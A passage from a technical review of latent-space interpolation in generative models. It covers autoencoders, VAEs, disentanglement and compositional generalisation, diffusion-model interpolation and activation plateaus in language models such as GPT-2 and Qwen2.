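| Dropout | Removes a random half of the code | 2.85 | 0.74 |
| Denoising | Adds noise to the input image | 4.21 | 0.66 |
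| VAE | Adds noise to the code and penalises distance from the prior | 1.21 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial autoencoder | Uses a critic to match the codes to the prior | 3.26 | 0.14 |
| VQ-VAE | Replaces codes with the nearest entries in a learned list | 5.41 | 0.77 |
| ACAI | Uses a critic on decoded mixtures | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The VAE's images looked like real lines, but its paths were no smoother than the plain autoencoder's. The adversarial autoencoder turned the line smoothly, but its images got worse in the middle of the path. Both models match their codes to the same kind of bell curve, so filling the code space this way doesn't guarantee a gradual path. The dropout model repeated the first line and then switched abruptly to the second, probably because a decoder trained to reconstruct an image from any half of its code learns to ignore large changes in that code.

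An autoencoder can represent the angle correctly and still get a poor Smoothness score. The angle is a circular factor, like the weekday, so suppose the codes form a perfect ring and the decoder uses only a code's direction from the centre. Between two lines 90 degrees apart, the picture turns at most 1.27 times its average speed. Between lines 170 degrees apart, the straight path passes close to the centre of the ring, where the picture turns at 7.7 times its average speed.

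The lines task has only one factor, so there is nothing to combine and neither score is evidence about compositionality. Berthelot and colleagues came closer to testing it when they asked whether models that interpolate well also separate a picture's class from its other features. They trained a single-layer classifier on each model's codes. On photographs of house numbers, with 256-dimensional codes, the classifier recognised the digit 85.1% of the time with ACAI and 22.7% with the plain autoencoder.

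The other models don't fit this pattern. The adversarial autoencoder, second only to ACAI in Smoothness, reached 22.8% accuracy on the house numbers, slightly below a classifier that used the raw pixels (23.5%). The denoising autoencoder interpolated badly on the lines task but reached 77.9% on the house numbers. ACAI probably improves both the paths and the codes, but these results give little reason to infer good codes from good paths. *On Adversarial Mixup Resynthesis* (2019) also trains on mixed codes, and its gains in representation quality were sometimes only a few percentage points.

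The rankings may also depend on the data. *Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space* (2020) compared several of these models on photographs of objects and on a dataset of poles. The adversarial autoencoder's interpolations changed abruptly, and ACAI produced unrealistic images in the middle of its paths. The paper's own method, which adds losses for smoothness and for consistency between encoder and decoder, produced better-looking interpolations in the published examples.

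### Paths between sentences

Bowman and colleagues applied the test to text. Their encoder and decoder were recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. A plain autoencoder produced ungrammatical sentences along the path, such as "horses are to buy any groceries" between a sentence about buying groceries and one about a favourite animal. In the VAE's published paths, every intermediate sentence was grammatical. One path began with "i want to talk to you", passed through "i want to be with you" and its negation, and ended with a sentence about a woman who didn't want to be with a man.

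Fluency is weak evidence about the code, however, because the decoder is a language model. At each step it also receives the preceding words, which are often enough to continue a sentence grammatically. Most of Bowman and colleagues' first training runs ended with a decoder that ignored the code. To correct this, they introduced the penalty gradually, so that the model first learned to put information into the code, and hid some of the preceding words from the decoder during training. Even then, in a standard test on newspaper text, the penalty was only 2 out of a total loss of 101, so the code carried very little information. When they hid all the preceding words, the penalty rose to 15 out of 125, but the sentences were no longer plausible English.

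The codes that did carry information mostly encoded the number of words and their parts of speech. Sentences with the same structure but opposite sentiment could have similar codes. Interpolating through such a space can produce sentences that are all grammatical but whose meanings don't fall between those of the endpoints.

*Syntax-Infused Variational Autoencoder for Text Generation* (2019), which gave syntax its own latent space, describes a path between two random points as smooth and grammatical. The first sentence on the path is about a player in January 2014 and the last is about "american advances", but one in between mentions the First World War, which appears in neither. *Natural Language Generation with Neural Variational Models* (2018) compared a plain autoencoder with a VAE and attributed the VAE's continuous space to the penalty. The penalty explains why intermediate codes decode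 to sentences, but not why those sentences have the content they do.

Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2018) got different results from straight-line interpolation and vector arithmetic in *Natural Language Multitasking*. They used speeches from the European Parliament to train autoencoders that read and write one character at a time. Besides reproducing each sentence, some models had to translate it into German or label its parts of speech. The extra tasks caused the codes to group by sentence structure. When the researchers automatically grouped the codes of 14 types of sentence, the grouping misplaced 51 sentences with the simplest model and none with a model that did all three tasks.

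Points on the straight line between two sentences' codes often decoded to pseudo-English, such as "Is this what nath we affend?". The three-task model produced some non-words, though fewer than a model without part-of-speech labels. Brunner and colleagues then took the code for "I am one", subtracted the code for "I am two" and added the code for "You are two". The three-task model decoded the result as "You are one". This is the vector form of the equal-midpoint identity. By their count, such arithmetic worked in three of five cases with the three-task model and in none of the five with the other model. They had not selected the cases for success. Five cases are too few to establish much, but the three-task model seems to have had a partly additive code, even though its straight lines left the region of real sentences.

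Unlike these autoencoders, the language model GPT-2 has no single latent for a sentence. Subramani and Suresh (2020) created one in *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models*. They kept the model's weights fixed and added a vector of 768 numbers at the embeddings, at every layer and before the final output layer. For each target sentence, they adjusted this vector by gradient descent until the model produced the sentence. This worked almost perfectly for sentences of up to 100 words. They then interpolated between the vectors for two sentences.

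Some midpoints were fluent and even apt. Between "Mine is a long and a sad tale!" and a sentence about an old civil war cemetery, the model produced "It's a long-running civil war." Another path, from strobe lights on a beach to "Just a little skid, that's all", included a claim about a popular YouTube video and, at t = 0.6, a string in which "B" repeated 24 times. A third path, from a sentence about a woman who is a riddle to one about the Taiwan stock exchange, included a garbled web address. The paths also had plateaus near their ends. In five of the six published pairs, the output at t = 0.2 was still the first sentence, word for word, and in five it was already the second sentence at t = 0.8.

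These vectors are not necessarily GPT-2's own representations of the sentences. Several different vectors could reproduce the same sentence, so the straight line between two sentences depends on which vectors are chosen. The method could also make the model reproduce most sequences of random tokens, though with about five times the error. A vector that can do this works more like instructions to the model than like a summary of meaning. The fluent midpoints show that GPT-2 tends to write English even under unfamiliar instructions, though the gibberish shows that it doesn't always do so.

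### Traversals and separated factors

Researchers usually show that a VAE trained on images has separate factors with a *latent traversal*. They encode an image, change one number in the code in small steps while keeping the others fixed, and decode each result. Ideally, changing one number only moves the object sideways, and changing another only changes its size. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues made such traversals the standard display with the β-VAE in 2017. This model multiplies the VAE's penalty by a factor β greater than 1. The stronger penalty discourages the model from storing information in each number of the code, which in practice often leads it to give different factors different numbers.

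A traversal is a straight-line path along one axis of the latent space. Researchers call a code *disentangled* if each factor has its own number or numbers, whatever the values of the other factors. Such a code is additive, because the vector is the sum of one part for each factor. Disentanglement is stricter than additivity, because it also requires the directions to match the axes. But a row of pictures decoded along one traversal shows the effect of changing a number for only one starting image. Changing the same number might have a different effect on another image, just as the redness vector affected the jellyfish and the goldfinch differently in Jahanian and colleagues' GAN.

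The VAE objective doesn't guarantee disentangled codes. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that learning such codes without labels is impossible in general, unless the model and the data have some helpful bias. We can't tell from the images alone which arrangement of the factors is right, as with the rotated GAN latents. In their large set of experiments, random seeds and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and identifying the well-disentangled models required labels. A good traversal may therefore reflect a lucky seed as much as a method that reliably separates factors. Horan and colleagues (2021) showed that disentangling without labels is possible when the factors are sufficiently non-Gaussian and small changes in them preserve distances.

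### Separate factors that don't recombine

Even with the factors fully separated, a model may not be able to combine them in new ways. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by leaving combinations out of the training data. They used dSprites, a set of simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, rotation and position, and 3D Shapes, coloured objects in a room with coloured walls and floor. There were three kinds of split:

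| Split | Missing from dSprites | Missing from 3D Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Small ellipses in one corner, at rotations of 120 to 240 degrees | One shape at one size and angle, with one range of colours for object, wall and floor |
| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half | All oblong objects in half of the colours |
| Extrapolation | Everything in the right half | All floors in half of the colours |

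The first split removes only one of 243 blocks of combinations in dSprites, so the training set still contains very similar pictures. In the second, the training set has squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but no squares on the right, so the model has to combine a familiar shape with a familiar position. The third requires more than recombination, because the training set has nothing on the right.

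Montero and colleagues trained an ordinary VAE, β-VAEs with β of 8 and 12, and three versions of FactorVAE, a variant that penalises statistical dependence between the latents. They ran each with three random seeds and measured disentanglement by how neatly individual latents predicted individual factors. All the models could reconstruct the missing pictures in the first split, but none could in the second or third, however disentangled they were. When they failed, the entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, whereas the disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen in that position.

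They also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true factor values as input. This code is perfectly disentangled by construction, so it is exactly additive, even for the missing combinations. The decoder had a lower loss than the other models but still couldn't generate the missing combinations.

On a straight line from a square on the left to a square on the right, the part of this code that represents shape doesn't change. If the decoder behaves as the disentangled models did, the picture will still turn into another shape somewhere past the middle. The output would then fail to preserve the shape the endpoints share, entirely because of the decoder. A line that stays on the left would show a square moving steadily, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

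Perhaps reconstruction gives a model too little reason to treat factors independently. Montero and colleagues therefore set a harder task, in which the model had to change one property of an image, such as its shape, to match a second image. Training on this task produced highly disentangled codes without a stronger penalty. The loss was 37 on training images and 14 on the missing combinations for the first split, 50 and 346 for the second, and 32 and 19,139 for the third.

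A year later, Montero, Bowers and colleagues tested whether the encoder also fails, in *Lost in Latent Space*. They used the same task and splits of the second kind, and added MPI3D, a dataset of objects on a robot arm. In models with very high disentanglement scores, the encoder shifted the codes of the missing combinations towards those of combinations from training. This also happened when they dropped the decoder and trained the encoder to predict the true factor values directly. A model could therefore pass an equal-midpoint test that uses only combinations from training, even if its code stops being additive outside them, so at least one of the four corners should be a combination the model has never seen.

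The models did succeed with some missing pairs. In 3D Shapes, they could combine floor and wall colours they had not seen together, and in MPI3D, they could draw a cylinder against a background colour they had not seen it with. Here each factor controls different pixels, so a model can learn the floor and the wall separately. Shape and position, by contrast, determine the same pixels. To draw a square in a new place, a model must have learned how the two factors combine, and separate codes for them don't contain that information. Two more elaborate VAEs, one with discrete latents for factors such as shape and one designed to learn transformations, had the same difficulty.

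The type of decoder didn't explain the failures either. In earlier work, a model with a spatial broadcast decoder, which combines the code with a grid of image coordinates, had drawn circles in a part of the image where none had appeared during training. Montero and colleagues replicated this result, but the same kind of model failed when they added a second shape to the training data and removed only one of the two shapes from that region.

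Other results are consistent with theirs, with some exceptions. They cite a comparison of 17 learning methods by Schott and colleagues, in which generalisation was moderate on some artificial datasets and much worse on realistic ones. But *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports better reconstructions of unseen combinations after disentangling. In its examples from 3D Shapes, the baseline models often produced the shape that had accompanied the object's colour in training. Shape and colour affect the same pixels, so the improvement is hard to reconcile with a general failure on pairs of factors that do this. One difference is that the method uses classifiers to separate the factors, instead of relying on a penalty alone.

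Montero and colleagues suggested that separate factors may be necessary but not sufficient, and that a model may also need a way to bind them together while keeping them independent. Another possibility is that sufficiently varied training data makes disentangling unnecessary. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) calls the original hope for VAEs reasonable but the early successes not robust, and turns to models that represent each object in a scene separately. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) focuses on turning latents into a picture, the step at which the decoder with perfect inputs had failed. Uselis and colleagues derived additive codes from the ability to handle new combinations, but the decoder experiment shows that additive codes don't guarantee that ability.

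## Running the test on diffusion models

A VAE's decoder turns a code into a picture in one pass, and Montero and colleagues found that this pass can fail even when the code separates the factors perfectly. A diffusion model makes dozens or hundreds of passes, each starting from the previous one's output. These repeated passes give the model many chances to turn an odd mixture into a plausible picture, and they give the experimenter at least five places to interpolate. In the table, the denoiser is the network that removes the noise, usually a U-Net, and its bottleneck is the middle layer, where it compresses the picture most.

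| Place | What a straight line mixes | What happens to the mixture next |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | Two patterns of pure noise | All the denoising steps follow |
| Partly noised images | Two superimposed pictures, plus noise | The remaining steps repaint whatever the noise hides |
| Text embedding | The word vectors of two prompts, position by position | The mixture influences the image only through cross-attention |
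| Bottleneck activations | Two compressed summaries of a noisy picture | The second half of the U-Net combines the mixture with information that bypassed the bottleneck |
| Autoencoder latents, in latent diffusion | Two finished pictures in compressed form, patch by patch | The decoder produces the image with no further denoising |

### Starting noise

Song and colleagues followed an arc between two starting noises and used their deterministic sampler to generate each image in 50 steps. The published rows of images show meaningful changes from one sample to another. The researchers had reason to expect this, because a given starting noise produced an image with much the same high-level features whether the sampler took 20 steps or 1,000.

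A path between two starting noises reveals less about a diffusion network than a path between latents reveals about a GAN. Deterministic sampling approximately follows a differential equation, and if the denoiser is perfect, that equation depends only on the training distribution and the noise schedule. Two perfect denoisers would therefore turn the same noise into the same image, even if their activations were arranged differently. If colour and shape combined additively in the starting noise, this would be a property of the data and the sampling procedure, and would not show that the network stores them separately.

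The shortening of mixed vectors is also much worse than in a GAN. The starting noise in Stable Diffusion 2.1 has 36,864 numbers, so its typical length is 192, still with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The midpoint of two independent noise samples has a length of about 136, which is roughly 80 standard deviations too short.

Bodin, Stere and colleagues derived a correction for any weighted sum in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models*. Suppose the latents x₁, …, x_K are independent draws from a bell curve with mean μ, and y = w₁x₁ + … + w_Kx_K. Let m be the sum of the weights and q the sum of their squares. Then y has mean mμ and q times the original variance, and

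z = (1 − m/√q) μ + y/√q

has exactly the distribution of a single latent. For the average of three noises in Stable Diffusion, each weight is ⅓, so m = 1 and q = ⅓. The average has a length of about 111, and dividing it by √⅓ restores the length to 192. The first term is zero in this model because μ is zero. If every coordinate had a mean of 5 instead, rescaling a midpoint would raise the mean to 7.07, and the first term would subtract the extra 2.07.

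Bodin and colleagues tested this on 1,250 pairs of photographs. They ran the sampler backwards (*inversion*) to find each photograph's starting noise. Each pair shared a class, so a classifier could check whether the path preserved it. The classifier recognised the right class in 3.9% of the images from straight lines, 64.6% from arcs and 67.4% from corrected lines. The Fréchet inception distances were 199, 42.6 and 38.9, respectively. The corrected lines' small advantage over arcs may partly reflect pacing. For two noises at a right angle, both methods follow the same curve, but a quarter of the way along, the arc has turned 22.5 degrees and the corrected line only 18.4, so the corrected line's images stay closer to an endpoint.

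A prompt can also keep the class fixed, in which case the preserved class isn't evidence about the noise. Bodin and colleagues, for example, used a prompt to make sure that a grid of interpolated sports cars contained only sports cars.

A vector of the most likely length can still produce a failed image, as one with the same value in every coordinate did. Noise recovered from a photograph can also differ from Gaussian noise, though more subtly. Many recovered vectors reproduced their photographs almost perfectly but failed a statistical test for Gaussian noise, and interpolating between them often gave poor images. This may explain why *NoiseDiffusion* (2024) found artefacts on arcs between natural photographs but none on arcs between images the model had generated.

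The bigger problem for a test of composition is that the correction assumes the latents are independent. In an additive code, two pictures of red objects share a component. If that component accounts for half of each latent's squared length, the midpoint has a length of 166, and the correction stretches it to 235, which is far too long. The correction also distorts vector arithmetic in an exactly additive code, where A − B + C already equals the fourth latent and the correction would shrink it to 58% of its length. One advantage of the correction over an arc is that its factor depends only on the weights, so two midpoints that coincide before the correction still coincide after it.

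### Partly noised images and prompts

A partly noised image is a weighted sum of a picture I and Gaussian noise ε:

x = √a I + √(1−a) ε

where a falls from 1 for a clean picture to nearly 0 for pure noise. The straight-line path between two such images is

√a [(1−t)I + tI′] + √(1−a) [(1−t)ε + tε′]

The first bracket is an ordinary cross-fade of pixels. At low noise, the result is a double exposure, and the denoiser can correct little of it. At high noise, only rough areas of light and colour remain, so the denoiser has to generate the rest.

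In the second bracket, the noise falls to 71% of its full strength at the midpoint. Interpolating along an arc restores the noise but also strengthens the pictures by up to 41%. The stronger pictures matter little when the noise is heavy, but *Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the assumption behind arcs holds only at sufficiently high noise levels. A simple alternative is to add the same noise to both pictures. The second bracket then equals ε at every point, so the straight line keeps the noise at full strength.

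One can also interpolate along curved paths. *Be Tangential to Manifold* (2025) extends the pull-back approach to noised images, which have far more dimensions than the latents of a typical VAE. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the pull-back metric for deterministic samplers and a metric on probability distributions for random samplers, because with random sampling each point can lead to many images. Like the curved paths in VAEs, these paths are better suited to finding smooth transitions than to testing for an additive code.

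Mixing text embeddings pairs the words of two prompts by position. Between "a red cube" and "a blue sphere", "red" is mixed with "blue" and "cube" with "sphere", but adding "small" to one prompt misaligns the words. The text encoder also lets the vector for "cube" depend on the word "red", so each word vector may already combine several factors. The prompt matters most in the early steps of generation. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 captions in Stable Diffusion to measure how much the caption changed the directions in which the denoiser responds most strongly. The difference was large until about 30% of the way through generation and then declined.

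### Bottleneck activations

Researchers have found the best evidence of additive behaviour in the bottleneck. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, kept a trained model fixed and added vectors to its bottleneck activations. They used CLIP to find vectors that produced a chosen change, such as a smile.

Their edits rely on a detail of the sampling formula. In each deterministic step, the denoiser estimates the noise e in the current image x, and the next image is

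√a′ (x − √(1−a) e)/√a + √(1−a′) e

with a′ slightly larger than a. The first term contains a prediction of the finished picture, and the second puts some noise back. Suppose a = 0.50 and a′ = 0.51, and an edit changes e by δ. The first term changes by −0.714δ and the second by +0.700δ, so almost nothing remains of the edit. Kwon and colleagues therefore used the edited activation only in the first term and the original activation in the second. As *GeoNaviDiff* describes the method, it makes these edits in an early interval, continues normally, and adds fresh noise during a final interval. Kwon and colleagues introduced this last stage to improve image quality.

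One vector had the same effect on different images, and scaling the vector scaled the change. Adding the vectors for two attributes changed both attributes. These results held for several U-Net designs and for images of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) treats the activations from all the denoising steps as the latent space, so an "activation" here can mean a series of vectors.

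This is much closer to the additive prediction than a smooth row of pictures is. But Kwon and colleagues searched for vectors that had the desired effect, so the experiments mainly test how the rest of the network responds to an added vector. They don't show that the activations of naturally smiling and unsmiling faces differ by that same vector. Researchers could test this directly by recording the activations of four pictures at the same denoising step and checking the equal-midpoint identity. Completely overwriting an activation is less decisive in a U-Net than in a language model, because skip connections carry detailed information around the U-Net's bottleneck and the noisy image carries information from one step to the next.

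Park and colleagues used the pull-back metric to find the directions in which a fixed-size step in the noised image changes the bottleneck activation most. Steps along these directions at the start of denoising changed coarse attributes such as age or species, and steps 40% of the way through changed fine ones such as nose colour or expression.

In an additive code, a direction found in one image should work in another. Park and colleagues tested this by transferring directions between images through the bottleneck. The transferred edits had consistent effects at the start of denoising but worked less well 40% of the way through. Across pairs drawn from 15 samples, the sets of strongest directions also grew less alike as denoising progressed. So the bottleneck may be roughly additive for coarse attributes early in denoising, but the evidence for details is much weaker. The growing difference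 between the sets doesn't disprove additivity, because two images can respond most strongly to different directions even if every direction means the same thing in both.

Park and colleagues assumed that the bottleneck space is flat, based on Kwon and colleagues' results, so their method doesn't independently test whether it is. They also found that edits weren't always clean. Adding a beard to an image of a woman turned her into a man, which they attributed to the training data, and some directions in Stable Diffusion caused abrupt changes.

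Many newer image models have no U-Net. *FluxSpace Disentangled Semantic Editing in Rectified Flow Models* (2025) edits images in transformer-based models by adding vectors to the outputs of their attention layers. These edits can add a smile or change the style of the whole image. Linear edits therefore also work outside the U-Net bottleneck, but a successful edit in a transformer is limited as evidence in the same ways as one in a U-Net.

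### Autoencoder latents

In latent diffusion, one can skip the denoiser and mix two finished latents. Luan, Goh and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation*, where their method confined generated faces to mixtures of a few example latents. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, they found that interpolating along a straight line was reliable only when the examples matched in both structure and spatial layout. Interpolating along an arc also required aligned images. Of the six pairs of faces they show, the three that differed in pose or layout decoded to implausible faces midway, while the three aligned pairs gave coherent faces throughout.

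Luan and colleagues attribute the failures to a curved representation manifold. A simpler explanation is that the latent is a grid in which each cell mostly describes one patch of the image, so interpolating along a straight line blends patches that occupy the same place. If one face looks ahead and the other looks sideways, an eye may blend with a cheek. Aligned faces would look fairly good even in a cross-fade of raw pixels, so a pixel cross-fade of the same pairs is the obvious comparison.

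Factors that occupy different cells in such a grid will be nearly additive regardless of what the autoencoder has learned about them. If the sky is in the upper cells and a car is in the lower ones, changing the sky's colour barely changes the car's cells. A fairer test of the code uses factors that affect the same cells, such as an object's colour and shape.

### Values missing from the training data

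In most interpolation experiments, the training data include the intermediate values. A model that draws a slight smile between a broad smile and a neutral face has probably trained on thousands of slight smiles. For *Going beyond Compositions, DDPMs Can Produce Zero-Shot Interpolations* (2024), Deschenaux and colleagues trained diffusion models only on clearly smiling and clearly unsmiling faces, then generated slightly smiling ones using a sampling procedure designed for the purpose. They also interpolated between noised images in models trained only on extremes, and consistently got better results along arcs than along straight lines. The slight-smile result depends on how well the filtering worked, since the models could have learned the middle of the range from any slight smiles left in the training set.

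Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, treat the same ability as a fault. Their simplest dataset has numbers in three tight clusters around 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers and drew 100 million samples. A small fraction fell between the clusters, where the true distribution has almost no probability. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap. More training data also produced fewer in-between samples. With 25 clusters on a two-dimensional grid, the in-between samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

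In-between samples appear because the network only approximates a perfect denoiser. Suppose the data consist of two points. A perfect denoiser's best guess of the original is an average of the two, weighted as for the VAE that had memorised two images, with the standard deviation of the noise in place of the spread σ. As the noise shrinks, the change from one point to the other becomes a step, so a perfect denoiser ends at one of the two points from almost any starting position. A network learns a gentler slope, and some samples end up on it. Aithal and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the network's output with the exact function, after which no in-between samples appeared.

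The slight smiles plausibly come from the same smoothing. A perfect denoiser for the filtered faces would almost never produce one, because the filtered training distribution contains none. The network's error is useful for faces because slight smiles exist in the world, but harmful for the three clusters because the experimenters decided that 1.5 was not a valid value. The training data doesn't distinguish these cases, so an intermediate output shows that the model does more than replay its examples, but not that it has learned a real continuous factor.

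Both experiments mainly concern values of a single factor, not combinations of factors. Another of Aithal and colleagues' datasets comes closer to testing combination. Each image has three columns. A triangle may appear in the first, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with a probability of one half. No training image contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated images did. In a two-dimensional plot of the bottleneck activations, images with squares at both the top and the bottom lay between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. Aithal and colleagues concluded that the model was interpolating in its representation space.

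The plot was made with t-SNE, which distorts distances, so a group that lies between two others in the plot may not lie between them in the full activation space. The forbidden images might also come from recombining parts, which would be evidence for composition. A model that stores "there is a square here" separately for each place could produce them by switching on two of these parts at once. Comparing the midpoint of two one-square activations with real two-square activations would help decide between blending and recombination. The same ambiguity affects the hands with six to eight fingers that the model drew after training on 5,000 photographs, since an extra finger might come from blending two hands or from adding one more copy of a reusable part.

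### New combinations

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on synthetic objects that varied in factors such as shape, colour and size, withheld some combinations, and tested directly whether the models could generate them. This ability appeared quite suddenly during training. Their explanation is that a model must get every factor right to produce a new combination, so its accuracies on the separate factors multiply. If it gets each of three factors right half the time, independently, it gets all three right only 12.5% of the time, but at 90% per factor it gets all three right 73% of the time. Combinations involving rarer values took many more training steps to learn.

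Montero and colleagues' decoder, in contrast, failed on withheld ranges even with the true factor values as input. The difference in results may be partly due to the teams withholding different combinations, so the comparison doesn't show that diffusion models combine factors better in general. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) found that some conditional diffusion models could draw scenes with more objects than any training scene contained, while others couldn't. In the successful models, the denoiser's output at each location depended mainly on nearby pixels and on the part of the instructions relevant to that location. Forcing a failing model to work in this local way made it succeed.

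This kind of composition doesn't require an additive code at the bottleneck. A local denoiser can draw a fourth object because it handles each region almost separately, just as Montero and colleagues' models could combine floor and wall colours they had not seen together. This kind of composition also gives no reason to expect coherent interpolation paths. Halfway between a scene with a cube on the left and one with the cube on the right, a local denoiser may well draw two cubes or none, even though both endpoints contain exactly one.

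### Whether the denoiser can hide a broken path

A denoiser can't repair everything, as shown by the straight lines in starting noise, which lost the class in 96% of images. It learns to restore pictures that contain a particular amount of Gaussian noise, so a mixture with too little noise, or the wrong kind, is outside its training.

Within that range, though, it can hide a lot. Averaging the pixels of two photographs of different cats on the same sofa produces a double exposure, which is clearly invalid. If the experimenter then adds enough noise to obscure the fur and faces but not the rough layout, the denoiser may well draw one ordinary cat on the sofa. The cat's colour could be between those of the originals, and the sofa would survive because it was in both photographs. Such a path could meet all four criteria for coherence even though the experimenter mixed only pixels, not learned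 representations.

If the denoiser heavily repairs unfamiliar mixtures by replacing them with more common images, its outputs may be less varied. *There and Back Again* (2024) generated images from 20,000 starting noises, recovered the noises by inversion, and interpolated between the recovered versions. The resulting images were less varied than those made by interpolating the original noises, especially near the middle of the path. This is consistent with heavy repair, though the study doesn't establish it as the cause. A validity score would not measure this loss of variety.

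Aithal and colleagues offer another way to detect in-between samples, using the prediction of the finished picture that the denoiser implies at every step. For ordinary samples this prediction settles down, but for in-between samples it keeps changing late in the process. By setting a threshold on the variance of the predictions, they could discard 95% of the forbidden shape images and keep 95% of the permitted ones. On images of hands, the figures were only 80% and 81%. On an interpolated path, high variance at a point may mean that the denoiser's prediction is switching between two alternatives, even if the final picture looks fine.

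The most useful control is to average each pair of endpoint pictures pixel by pixel, add noise to the level at which the main experiment intervenes, and denoise with the same sampler, prompt and random seed. If the activation path scores no better than this baseline, its coherence is not evidence about the activations. The equal-midpoint test can avoid this problem by adding the same noise to all four pictures, recording their bottleneck activations, and measuring the distance between the two midpoints before any further denoising.

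## Running the test on language models: plateaus and jumps

Unlike diffusion models, language models are not trained to repair noisy inputs, yet they often respond to a mixture of two activations almost as if it were one of the two. As an activation in an early layer moves from its value on one prompt to its value on another, the output often changes little at first, shifts abruptly near the middle, and then settles close to its final value.

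The standard experiment takes two prompts that differ only in their last token and interpolates at that token after the first layer, as with the two prompts about the house at the end of the street. Let F(X) be the residual stream after the last layer when the vector X replaces the first prompt's activation. Janiak and colleagues plot the *relative distance*

D(t) = ‖F(A) − F((1−t)A + tB)‖ / ‖F(A) − F(B)‖

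which is 0 at A and 1 at B. A variant uses the output's distance from each end, d_A and d_B:

r(t) = d_A / (d_A + d_B)

Neither measure depends on whether the output makes sense. If the outputs at the two ends are 2 units apart and the output for a mixture is 10 units from both, r is 0.5, the same as for an output exactly halfway between them. D is 5, which is at least a sign of a problem. Neither measure reflects the size of the change, because two prompts with nearly identical outputs still produce a curve that runs from 0 to 1.

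### Plateaus in GPT-2

The first of these experiments tested a theory about *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite at right angles. Each active feature then slightly affects the readouts for other features. A network that computes with such features over many layers would need to suppress this interference, a process called *error correction*. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, reasoned that small disturbances to a real activation should therefore have little effect on the output.

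Researchers ran GPT-2 small on 10-token passages of web text and changed the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token. Rotating a real activation by up to about 40 degrees towards a random one barely changed the next-token probabilities. When they started from an activation drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities changed as soon as the rotation began.

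They also predicted that moving in some directions would leave the plateau sooner than moving in others. They estimate that a real activation has around 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random disturbance spreads a little noise over many features, whereas a step towards another real activation concentrates the change in a few hundred, so it should cross the error-correction threshold earlier, and in the experiment it did.

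Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this second comparison. The direction from A to B is B − A, so moving along it removes A as well as adding B. They tried directions that leave A out, such as the difference between two unrelated activations, on about 2 million tokens at layer 6. Directions that included −A changed the output more, whether the target was real or artificial. Without −A, real and artificial directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim then noted in the earlier report that he was less confident in its result about directions. The plateau result doesn't depend on that comparison, since it concerns the starting point.

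The flaw also affects interpolation, because a straight-line path from A to B always runs along B − A. Part of the change in the output may come from removing A rather than adding B.

Another complication is the choice of output measure. Many of Heimersheim and Mendel's plots use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the scores before the softmax change by small amounts δᵢ, the divergence is approximately

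½ Σ pᵢ (δᵢ − δ̄)²

where pᵢ is the original probability of token i and δ̄ is the average change, weighted by those probabilities. A tenth of a small change therefore produces only a hundredth of the divergence, so the curve starts out flat for any smooth readout. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, saw a step-like curve even when they disturbed the activation just before the model computes its scores, with no layers left to correct anything. This can't explain the contrast between real and artificial starting points, which Heimersheim and Mendel measured in the same way, but it is a good reason to use distances in the residual stream when looking for plateaus.

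### Similar and dissimilar prompts

Janiak and colleagues used such distances to compare pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. Three pairs were dissimilar: the house sentence ending in "very" or "in", a man who realised he "was" or "had", and a woman who picked up the phone to call "her" or "him". Their curves were all flat at each end with a sharp jump between. Three similar pairs, including one about a cloud of "mist" or "dust", had nearly straight curves. They concluded that dissimilar prompts occupy separate *stable regions*, within which the output hardly changes, while similar prompts probably share one.

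Giglemiani and colleagues found that the output on a GPT-2 plateau drifts at a low, steady rate until the jump. When both endpoints are on the same plateau, dividing by the small total distance stretches this drift over the whole range from 0 to 1. If they are right, the straight curve between "mist" and "dust" is not evidence of a continuous factor that runs from one to the other.

None of the pairs isolates a single factor, either. The last pair, "her" and "him", differs in grammar as well as gender, because "her" can be possessive and "him" can't. The model's top continuations were "mom" after "her" and a full stop after "him", so the jump may reflect grammar as much as gender.

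The larger experiments used 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from English books. Jumps were sharper in larger models, in both the Qwen2 family (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and the OLMo family (1 and 7 billion). They also sharpened during training, but stopped sharpening earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Untrained OLMo models had nearly straight curves, so a gradual path can mean that a network has learned nothing.

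Janiak and colleagues visualised the regions in OLMo-7B by taking a flat slice through three activations and colouring each point by how closely the model's output there resembled its output at each of the three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. As training continued, up to 2.75 trillion tokens, solid patches appeared, their borders sharpened, and some seemed to split.

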